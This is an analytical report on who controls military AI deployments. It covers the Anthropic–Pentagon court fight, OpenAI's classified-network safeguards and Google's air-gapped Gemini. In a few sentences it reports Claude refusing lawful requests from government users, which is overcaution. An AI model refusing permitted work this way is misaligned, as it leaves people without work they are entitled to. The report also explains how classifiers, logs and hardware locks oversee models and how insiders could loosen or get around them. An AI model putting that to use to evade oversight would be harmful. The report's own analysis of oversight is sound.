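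The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and Lin observed that many suppliers of ordinary military software could also try to slip something harmful into an update. The Pentagon still claimed that it could no longer trust Anthropic in particular, relying on the company's public criticism, its insistence on the two limits, and a couple of incidents. Anthropic had argued openly for its restrictions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor, which does not look much like the behavior of a secret saboteur. But it had also said that dropping its limits would erode its founding purpose, and that is a motive for sabotage that more compliant vendors do not have.

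That would be a good enough reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The legal dispute was over whether it could also label the company a security risk.

### Two courts, two answers

The designations rested on different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts on March 9. Its case against the § 3252 designation went to Lin in San Francisco, and its case against the one under the 2018 act went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

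Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. In a later order, she noted that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other vendors. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

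The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The court based its refusal on which side would suffer more from waiting. It had not yet decided whether the designation was legal, but it agreed to hear the case quickly.

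At the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon then reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second petition challenging the reaffirmation. The court joined the two petitions.

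Meanwhile the government had changed its account of the danger. On March 17 Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic's access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and they focused on "poisoned" future versions.

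Lin gave final judgment on August 27, mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as covering covert attacks, which do not include a supplier arguing openly over contract terms. She thought the security rationale was probably a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She ruled against Anthropic on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

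Lin's finding on remote access seems solid, since the government had stopped disputing it. Her treatment of hidden behavior is less conclusive technically. She relied on the Pentagon's testing and on its failure to offer evidence that the testing was inadequate or that its audit had found wrongdoing. That is a good reason for a court to rule against the accuser, but it does not mean the tests could reliably detect a behavior that a skilled vendor had trained into a model and wanted to hide.

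The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person," not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. As the National Law Review explains, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the company's motive did not matter.

Katsas also pointed to evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed a particular overseas military operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might fail to engage when needed.

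The incidents look less substantial in Lin's order. The refusals she describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. The refusals are evidence that restrictions designed for the public can block lawful official work, but they are weak evidence about a model built for the military. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a software supplier. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

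The two courts also seem to disagree on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits, but they are mostly describing different moments. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, and Katsas wrote that it could do so through training. Anthropic had no control over a model that was already running, but it had a great deal over how the next one would behave. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had abandoned its claim about control after deployment in this case too. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. By Lin's account, though, Anthropic could only offer a new model, and the Pentagon would decide whether to install it.

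The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She wrote that the ruling would leave a contractor to choose between accepting the defense secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat, which she did not think Congress had intended. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected on similar grounds. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

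On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the § 3252 designation is void but the one under the 2018 act remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

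### Control before and after delivery

Anthropic's control over Claude Gov effectively ended at delivery. Before then, it chose the training data and decided what the model would refuse, which version to offer, and whether to offer another. Afterwards, it could only wait for feedback or a request for a new model. The Pentagon had little influence over the training, but it could reject the model, and it controlled the use of any model it accepted.

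This explains why the government's argument changed. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but the company had no control over the model after delivery. The later claim, about poisoned updates, assumes only that a vendor controls its model before delivery, as every vendor does. An agency worried about poisoned updates needs better tests for all the models it buys, including those from vendors that have accepted every term. Even a vendor with no public red lines could have a faction of engineers with the same opportunity to tamper with a model during training.

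Anthropic had no access to the running model, so it could not sabotage it, but it also could not notice or prevent misuse. If an office in the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would not have seen the prompts or the resulting risk scores, and it could not have turned the model off. It might have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but the surveillance could have continued with the copy already installed.

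Claude Gov's trained refusals might have helped, but it is unclear how far its training reflected the two limits. Even a model trained to follow them has only the information users give it, and the same analysis of phone records could serve a lawful investigation with a warrant or an illegal program. Refusals probably work better against requests that are dangerous in themselves than against those that are wrong only because of who is asking and why.

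If neither the model nor the software around it enforced the two limits, an office that wanted to break them might therefore have needed only an ordinary account, not an ungated copy. The obstacles would have been people, such as a colleague who objected, a lawyer who refused to approve the project, or an official who looked at the risk scores. The vendor could have done little to stop a faction that controlled both its own office and the review of those scores.

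A vendor that cannot see the logs can still ask questions, as the Anthropic executive apparently did about the overseas operation. The Pentagon counted the question against the company, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the surrounding dispute as part of the case for excluding Anthropic. Executives at other vendors will probably be more careful about asking. That may suit a military that wants reliable suppliers, but it removes one of the few ways an outsider might have noticed a problem.

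The ruling could have a similar effect on training. A vendor cannot enforce limits that exist only in a contract, but it risks a designation for manipulation if it trains them into the model. The D.C. Circuit did not forbid such training, and the full court may take a different view. For now, a company that wants military customers has a good reason to drop any limit the Pentagon dislikes, and the government would then have to provide the missing checks itself.

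It could do this without giving a vendor a veto or requiring anyone to call the vendor in the middle of an operation. For example, it could send Claude Gov's risk scores to the Pentagon's inspector general, who could investigate unusual patterns of use.

### The cloud company's share

The division of powers below follows Lin's account of Claude Gov. "Probably" marks an inference from how cloud services normally work.

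| Power | Anthropic | The cloud company | The Pentagon and its prime contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a readable copy | Yes, the original | Probably, on the machines it runs | One of them received the model. Whether their staff can read the weights is unclear |
| Having machines to run it | Its own, outside the Pentagon's systems | Yes | Through the cloud company |
| Changing the gate | Before delivery only, through training | Tests each new model. Probably has the technical means to change software around it | The Pentagon approves each new model. They probably set any filters |
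| Seeing the logs | No | Probably some technical records. Access to prompts is unclear | Probably |
| Ending use | Can withhold new models, but cannot stop one in use | Probably could shut down the machines | Yes |

The cloud company, in the middle column, got the least attention in court because neither side accused it of anything. But it is probably the only party in the table with both a copy of the weights inside the Pentagon's systems and direct control of the machines. If the Pentagon or its contractor cannot read the weights themselves, a faction there would need someone at the cloud company to help it run a separate copy outside the normal controls, and that person might refuse. The company would be a much weaker check on officials who misused the ordinary service, because its engineers maintain the computers and have no authority to judge whether a military operation is lawful.

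Anthropic might also get around the limits on its access by persuading the cloud company to shut down the machines, if the company's staff can do so and Anthropic has enough influence over it. Lin's order does not name the companies involved. Amazon Web Services and Google, two of the largest cloud providers, each own at least 10% of Anthropic's stock, according to the disclosure statement in Anthropic's brief. There is no evidence that either has used its position in this way, and both have military business of their own to protect. But if either runs the machines, the Pentagon has given a part-owner of Anthropic the ability to shut them down.

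## OpenAI's agreement to run its own safeguards for the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon announced its break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military work. It accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic had refused. In return, by its own account, it kept safeguards that it could keep running and changing after the model was in use, which Anthropic never had with Claude Gov. The main public source for the terms is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and updated on March 2. It quotes only parts of the contract. The Pentagon has since released other contract papers, with much of the text blacked out.

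### What the two sides agreed

Under this agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices, which are computers built into field equipment such as drones. The company runs a safety stack around the models, claims "full discretion" over it, and can update the classifiers. It promised not to provide "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help officials use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase the company did not define.

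OpenAI also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The contract language it published is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of those requires human control, the sentence prohibits nothing. The ban on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to narrow both prohibitions by revising a directive.

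OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives little support for this reading. It gives a date for only one document, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, an analysis from early March, the blogger thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading.

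The surveillance clause caused the most trouble. It originally barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with existing law setting the limits. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained to Fortune (2026) that this left a gap, because US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and analyzing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. After a backlash from the public and its own employees, OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon on March 2 to new language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data the government has bought. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. OpenAI has since described its restrictions as contractual, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military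 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that it still held this position in late November.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that those agencies would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Such a modification could end the exclusion without the public knowing, since journalists had to sue to see earlier ones.

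OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. It mentions no smaller remedy, such as suspending one office's access or requiring the Pentagon to investigate. To terminate, OpenAI would have to learn of a breach, be confident enough to act on it, and risk a fight with a customer that had just designated another vendor a security risk. It would probably not take that risk over a minor or doubtful breach. The contract ends on June 15, 2027, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, so either side could also wait and decline to renew.

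### One request, from keyboard to answer

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, gave an example of what these safeguards have to handle. He thought the March language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but he played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for a way around it. This lawyer wants officials to be able to use location data from a broker to ask who in Tulsa, Oklahoma, had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day.

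The lawyer argues that this is not "surveillance", because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act uses that word for intercepting communications. He adds that a single search is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because both continue over time. A court might reject this, but the question would probably never reach one, since the people in Tulsa would not know that anyone had searched for them. thezvi reproduces the lawyer's argument in full.

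Suppose an officer at a military command wants to ask OpenAI's model a question. The officer first signs in to an account. The Pentagon decides who gets one, and OpenAI probably cannot see the orders or legal authority behind the request. The question then goes to a cloud cleared for classified work. OpenAI did not name the cloud company in its announcement, though SiliconANGLE notes that an earlier product, ChatGPT Gov, can run in Microsoft's government cloud.

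OpenAI has not published how its safety stack for the Pentagon is arranged, but such stacks usually run their checks in the same order. A classifier screens each question before it reaches the model and can block it. If the question gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. If the model answers, another classifier can check the answer and withhold it. These steps are automatic, so they can stop a request without anyone at OpenAI knowing about it.

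The system may also keep a record of the exchange, which cleared OpenAI staff might read later. By then they cannot block the answer, but they could tighten the classifier or raise the matter with someone in authority. OpenAI cannot see what happens to the answer after it leaves the service. The officer could put it in a report, act on it, or give it to a colleague in an intelligence agency that is not supposed to use the model.

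The Tulsa question is as hard for a classifier to judge as for a model trained to refuse, because its wording does not show whether the officer has a court order. If the classifier blocks all such questions, it will obstruct lawful work that the contract permits. If it lets them all through, compliance with the red line depends on the officer and the officer's superiors.

Cloud-only deployment is a similarly limited safeguard on weapons. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would require a model on the device. A drone that has to work without a data link would need one, but a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. The classifiers and staff would have to catch that use. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because the military would run such models in the cloud anyway.

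### What "independently verify" can mean

OpenAI wrote that its design would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This claim would be plausible for its commercial service, at least for misuse that leaves clear signs, because the company can read its own logs and investigate suspicious accounts. On a classified network, it needs the government's cooperation to do either. OpenAI cannot send classified prompts to its offices for review. Only employees with security clearances may read them, and only if the government accepts that their work requires it. The government grants those clearances and can revoke them.

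Updates could be slow too, because the Pentagon may want to test new classifiers before using them, as it did with every new version of Claude Gov. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even for unclassified work, an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it on August 31. If a classifier misses a new kind of misuse, OpenAI may know how to fix it well before the fix reaches the classified network.

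OpenAI's checking is therefore independent in that its own software and employees do it, but the Pentagon controls their access. The checking could still be valuable, because a faction in the Pentagon would have to hide its work from OpenAI's employees, and excluding them might attract attention. Its value also depends on whether the classifiers' warnings go to OpenAI's staff automatically, how many prompts the staff can read, and whom they may tell.

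The contract may answer these questions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of government records that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The OpenAI papers dated February 27 include a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely.

The same papers allow OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, which direct operations. These engineers may learn more about how officers use the model than anyone could from the logs. But they are badly placed to report those officers, because their daily job is to help them succeed. The cleared safety researchers seem better suited to reporting, if they can see enough of how the model is used.

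Some of the technical safeguards did not exist when OpenAI announced them. Fortune reported on March 2 that the company would enforce its red lines partly through systems it planned to build, and thezvi wrote around the same time that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman had contacted the Pentagon a day after it gave Anthropic an ultimatum, and the two sides had a framework within 24 hours, according to a New York Times account relayed in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Altman conceded that the announcement was rushed. He told staff that OpenAI did not yet fully understand which safeguards it needed and would work them out with the Pentagon.

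By July, OpenAI was describing its role more modestly. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. In them, OpenAI calls itself the wrong institution to oversee how governments use AI and accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants government overseers with enough authority, expertise and access to do the job, supplemented by audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. It also says it should not deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee their use.

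This plan is more realistic than the one from February because an inspector general can demand to see the court order behind the Tulsa search, and OpenAI cannot. But a government overseer may answer to the officials who are misusing the model. An outside company with its own access to the logs would be most useful in that case, but the July principles allow it to have limited access or none.

### P00003 and the "mission models"

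OpenAI and the Pentagon were already revising their 2025 prototype contract before the February agreement. One revision, numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", according to the copy the government released. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* revealed in September that the definition covers models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to P00003.

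Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the released copy appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the refusal language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The government's lawyer was less consistent about whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew that confirmation. Days later, the attorney wrote that it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. When TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI* covered the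 dispute in mid-September, the full contract was still not public.

OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and a signed copy containing the phrase would disprove it, so lying would be a considerable risk. Officials handling hundreds of pages can also easily release the wrong file. But either side could settle the dispute by publishing one paragraph. The February 27 version of the contract has the same heading about mission models, with everything under it blacked out. There is good evidence that somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses and that work on mission models continued, but the evidence of what OpenAI finally agreed to build is poor.

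A military has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. The public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for a consumer product but would make it useless to an officer whose lawful job is to plan them. A model that seldom refuses can still have safeguards. OpenAI could train it to refuse less and rely more on classifiers, which it can adjust for one customer without retraining anything. That would arguably be consistent with its promise not to supply "guardrails off" models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means little or no safeguards on the model, and the definition fits her reading as well as the more benign one.

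Whether anyone can copy the weights matters less if a vendor supplies a low-refusal model under contract. A faction with a copy of an ordinary model would need suitable machines and someone who can weaken the refusals. If it has accounts on the vendor's service instead, the cloud company provides the machines and the vendor has already reduced the refusals. The faction also gets maintenance and new versions. Because the contract permits the service, nobody breaks a rule by providing it, so fewer people have an obvious reason to object.

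When a government uses a model as a service instead of holding a copy, someone else may still be able to see the requests and stop them. With a low-refusal model, most of the protection therefore comes from the classifiers, the logs and the people who read them. Less is public about these than about any other part of OpenAI's agreement.

### Whether the safeguards are for show

In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", according to Fortune (2026). He wrote the memo within hours of Anthropic losing the government's business to OpenAI, and later apologized for it. He also criticized a classifier that Palantir had offered both companies, which he thought was meant to placate their employees. The Decoder cites a person familiar with OpenAI's plans who said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon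 business. If so, that criticism does not apply to OpenAI's stack.

A more damaging question is whether the contract lets OpenAI use its safeguards. The company claims full discretion over its safety stack, but the Pentagon has a right to every lawful use. The terms conflict whenever a classifier blocks something lawful. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that an "any lawful use" term would prevent a vendor from building its stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, unless the contract made an exception. If they were right, the March amendment matters even if Carson's evil lawyer could argue his way around it, because it gives OpenAI a contractual basis for blocking what it considers domestic surveillance.

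The D.C. Circuit made this more pressing in September, when it treated Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude as a form of manipulation. A classifier that enforces a vendor's limits restricts a model in much the same way, but from outside the weights. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon agreed to its safeguards. The strength of that reply would depend on the contract's wording, including the parts the government has redacted.

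OpenAI argues that no single layer of its safeguards has to be perfect. Even if the legal language is weak, it says, the models stay in the cloud, the classifiers keep running, and cleared employees are involved. The company also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. In March thezvi disputed this, writing that Claude Gov already had classifiers able to refuse requests and engineers able to monitor them. Judge Lin later found that Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything, which is closer to OpenAI's account. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, they are a stronger check than the one the Pentagon had before.

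The Pentagon's choice looks strange because it accused Anthropic of wanting an "operational veto", then accepted a system in which a vendor's software can stop a request in the middle of an operation. The best explanation may be thezvi's, that the deal rests mainly on trust. The Pentagon seemed willing to respect a technical refusal from a company that did not claim to be giving it orders. Altman's position was unclear. He said it was not up to OpenAI to decide what the law allows, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders.

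Trust between the current leaders may work well for some time, but either institution could replace its leader. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the amended terms, said the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies. The classifiers can block requests, so calling them "theater" seems too strong, but OpenAI has published no figures on how often they do so for the Pentagon or how many harmful requests they miss.

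### A vendor can also open its own gate

OpenAI has discretion over the safety stack, so it can loosen the filters as well as tighten them, and it already treats customers differently. In July it listed cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and bodies of the European Union, all under a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. It had also widened access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for selected US and allied public health and biodefense partners. Trusted access programs generally give vetted users help that a vendor withholds from the public.

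OpenAI also works with the British government on testing. Evaluators who want to measure what a model can do, rather than what its filters let through, need the vendor to turn some of those filters off. This is a good reason to turn them off, and governments would know less about dangerous abilities if vendors refused. But a vendor that can turn filters off for testing could also do so for other purposes. Even the cloud-only rule is a choice OpenAI made for the Pentagon, since it had put o3 on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos the year before.

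A faction inside OpenAI could already misuse the company's original weights, and the Pentagon agreement gives it another opportunity. A few employees who run the classified safety stack could relax it for one military office if a friendly official asked. Most of their colleagues might never find out because they have no access to the network. The same employees could also secretly tighten the filters, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic would do, or misuse what they learned from the prompts.

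OpenAI's July principles forbid uses that evade legal limits, elections or required oversight, and describe an internal process for building a kind of case law from decisions about particular deployments. OpenAI plans to share those precedents within the company, as far as security rules allow. This could help staff notice a decision that departs from earlier ones, but it would not help the public or an inspector general who has no access to the precedents. Private favors would be harder to hide if OpenAI's safety staff and a government watchdog could both read a log of every change to the safety stack.

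### The other companies on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced similar agreements with a larger group of companies. Noury, in Military Times, lists SpaceX (the owner of the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. The companies' systems are for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers data up to Secret, and Level 7, a label for more sensitive work.

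The Decoder presumes that the other seven accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. This is a reasonable guess about lawful use, especially since OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. But it doesn't mean the others also run their own safeguards, because "lawful operational use" describes what the Pentagon may do with a model, not who runs the classifiers or reads the logs.

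OpenAI's design would not suit all eight companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are large cloud providers, so their role may be to run other companies' models as well as to offer their own. Nvidia is best known for its chips. Customers can run Reflection's open-weight models without any safety stack from the developer.

Google is the closest comparison to OpenAI, since it develops frontier models and runs its own cloud. The contract papers on Google and xAI that The Intercept obtained have no section on system oversight. Those companies may have negotiated less control than OpenAI did, or the section may be in the documents on the other companies' classified deployments, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

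The most important term to look for is the one on changing safety filters. Google could run the filters while the Pentagon decides what they block, which would leave Google with little power over them. What The Intercept reported from Google's papers does not show whether the company's contract works this way.

### Who holds each power

The table follows OpenAI's description of its agreement. "Probably" again marks an inference from how cloud services normally work.

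| Power | OpenAI | The cloud company | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a readable copy | Yes, the original | Probably, on the machines it runs, unless OpenAI has locked it out | Apparently not, since deployment is cloud-only |
| Having machines to run it | Its own, outside the classified network | Yes | Through the cloud company |
| Changing the gate | Yes, through training and the safety stack. It may need approval to install updates | Probably has the technical means | Decides who has accounts. Its power over the filters is unknown |
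| Seeing the logs | Its classifiers can read requests. How much its cleared staff see is unknown | Probably some technical records. Access to prompts is unclear | Probably |
| Ending use | Can terminate the contract. Whether it can stop the running model is unknown | Probably could shut down the machines | Yes |

OpenAI's arrangement differs most from Claude Gov in the third row, because Anthropic could change Claude Gov only by supplying a new model. If OpenAI has the control it describes, officials need help from someone at OpenAI or the cloud company only for uses that the stack blocks. If the mission models do have minimal refusal rates, OpenAI's choice of classifiers determines how much the stack allows.

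## Google's Gemini on disconnected machines

Google sells governments a way to run its closed Gemini models in their own buildings without handing over the weights. Special hardware in the on-site machine is supposed to stop anyone there from reading the weights. If this works, the agency would get much of the secrecy it would have running its own model on site, and Google would still have the only readable copy. Google has explained in detail how this works on machines connected to the internet, but it has published much less about the disconnected machines that classified work requires.

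### What Google sells

Google Distributed Cloud is hardware and software that runs parts of Google's cloud on the customer's premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The connected version runs on the customer's own servers, while Google manages the software remotely. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no link to outside networks. Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

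To set up an air-gapped site, Google surveys the building and a hardware company ships the racks. Someone then downloads the software on a computer with internet access and carries it in on a portable drive, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains. Staff use a checksum, a short code computed from the files, to confirm that the files did not change on the way. These instructions cover the platform as a whole. Gemini's weights may arrive on the same drive or already be on the machines.

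The people running the machines may not work for the government. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google, a trusted partner or both can operate the platform, and customers can set requirements for the operators' citizenship and security clearances. In India, the phone company Airtel markets the platform to defense and government bodies and says its own teams manage it on site, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*. Google's standard terms also provide for customers who run the platform themselves. The terms cover both customer-owned systems and hardware that Google provides, so who owns a particular rack depends on the order.

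US authorities have cleared the platform for classified work. In April 2024, Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for Secret and Top Secret work by the intelligence agencies and Top Secret work by the Pentagon. The platform gained Impact Level 6 approval in May 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Google is ‘all in’ on government business* (2025). The 2024 approval came before Gemini was available on the platform, so it does not show that Gemini is cleared for Top Secret data. But Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services approved at Level 6, which covers Secret data.

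The clearest examples of government users are in Singapore, where the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency were early adopters of Gemini on one version of the platform or the other, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. In the United States, ExecutiveBiz's *Google Distributed Cloud Achieves DOD Impact Level 6 Authorization* reports that Google is providing cloud services to the Navy, but that does not mean the Navy runs Gemini on them. Google's 2026 agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks could also involve these machines, though there is no public confirmation.

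### Locking a model inside a machine

As at Los Alamos, the administrator of an ordinary server can probably read a model's weights from memory while the model runs, even if the weights are encrypted on disk. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this.

The processor and GPUs set aside protected memory that the server's administrator cannot read. The hardware then produces a signed report of the software loaded there, a step called attestation. Whoever controls the key that decrypts the model's weights compares the report with a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and sends out the model's answers, but not the weights.

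The same hardware can also protect the customer. In a statement carried by IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), Nvidia says prompts and training data stay hidden even from "the infrastructure operators". In 2025 Nvidia called this "dual-layer protection", because the model's owner can also guard against unauthorized access or tampering. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential computing software describe protecting a model on "untrusted infrastructure". When a ministry hosts the infrastructure, this means protecting the model from the ministry as well.

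According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, a Google technician installs the software for the connected version on a certified Dell server with eight H200 GPUs. The server has to stay in constant contact with Google for attestation. If contact stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until contact resumes. Google could therefore probably stop the model by refusing to renew the connection, even though the customer owns the server.

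An air-gapped site cannot contact Google for the key that decrypts Gemini's weights. Either a system on the site has to check the software and release the key, or Google has to seal the key into the hardware before delivery. Google has not publicly explained which method it uses for Gemini.

The air-gapped platform has its own key management service, which stores keys in tamper-resistant devices. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* says that customers can manage the keys that protect their stored data. This helps an agency protect its files from outsiders, including Google. But if the agency also controlled the key to Gemini, it could approve its own software and read the weights. Google has a commercial reason to prevent that, so it probably does, but the documents do not establish it.

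### Does the customer have the model?

The strongest claims about how Gemini's weights are protected come from Cirrascale, an American cloud company that resells the model on a Dell server that can run fully disconnected. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model stays only in memory and disappears when the power goes off. He said that if someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. VentureBeat concluded that even the customer cannot extract or inspect the weights.

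Driggers was selling the product, and one part of his account needs qualifying. He probably means that a readable copy of the model exists only in memory, which would be enough to support his main point. If the only copy of any kind were in memory, a disconnected server that lost power could not restart until somebody brought another. Google's specification for the connected server includes six 15.36-terabyte drives, about 92 terabytes in total, for the virtual machines that run the model. That is ample room for an encrypted copy, and the disconnected server may have similar storage.

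Google's contract terms suggest that some people on the customer's side can access the model files. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to limit access to Google's models to "Designated Persons", meaning a reasonable number of staff or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service. Only these people may have access to "copy, download, backup, write to, or modify" the models. Customers must also protect the storage media that hold the models, and government customers must delete or destroy the models when the order ends.

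The terms show that customers' staff may handle model files, but not that anyone can read Gemini's weights. A file that staff can copy may still be encrypted. The terms also apply to every model Google trained and has not released openly, including models for simpler jobs such as translation, some of which may be unprotected.

Fine-tuning (further training a finished model on the customer's own data) may create another exception. The terms allow customers to export a fine-tuned Google model where the service permits it. If Google permitted this for Gemini, an agency could have a version outside the locked machine. There is no public evidence that Google does, and allowing it would defeat much of the purpose of the lock.

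It is therefore plausible that in day-to-day use the customer has the machine but no access to the model's weights, though Google has not published enough to confirm this. A government is also more likely than a bank to be able to break the hardware protection. It has physical possession of the machine, plenty of time and its own laboratories, and no hardware protection is certain to withstand that combination. However, most misuse would not require breaking the protection.

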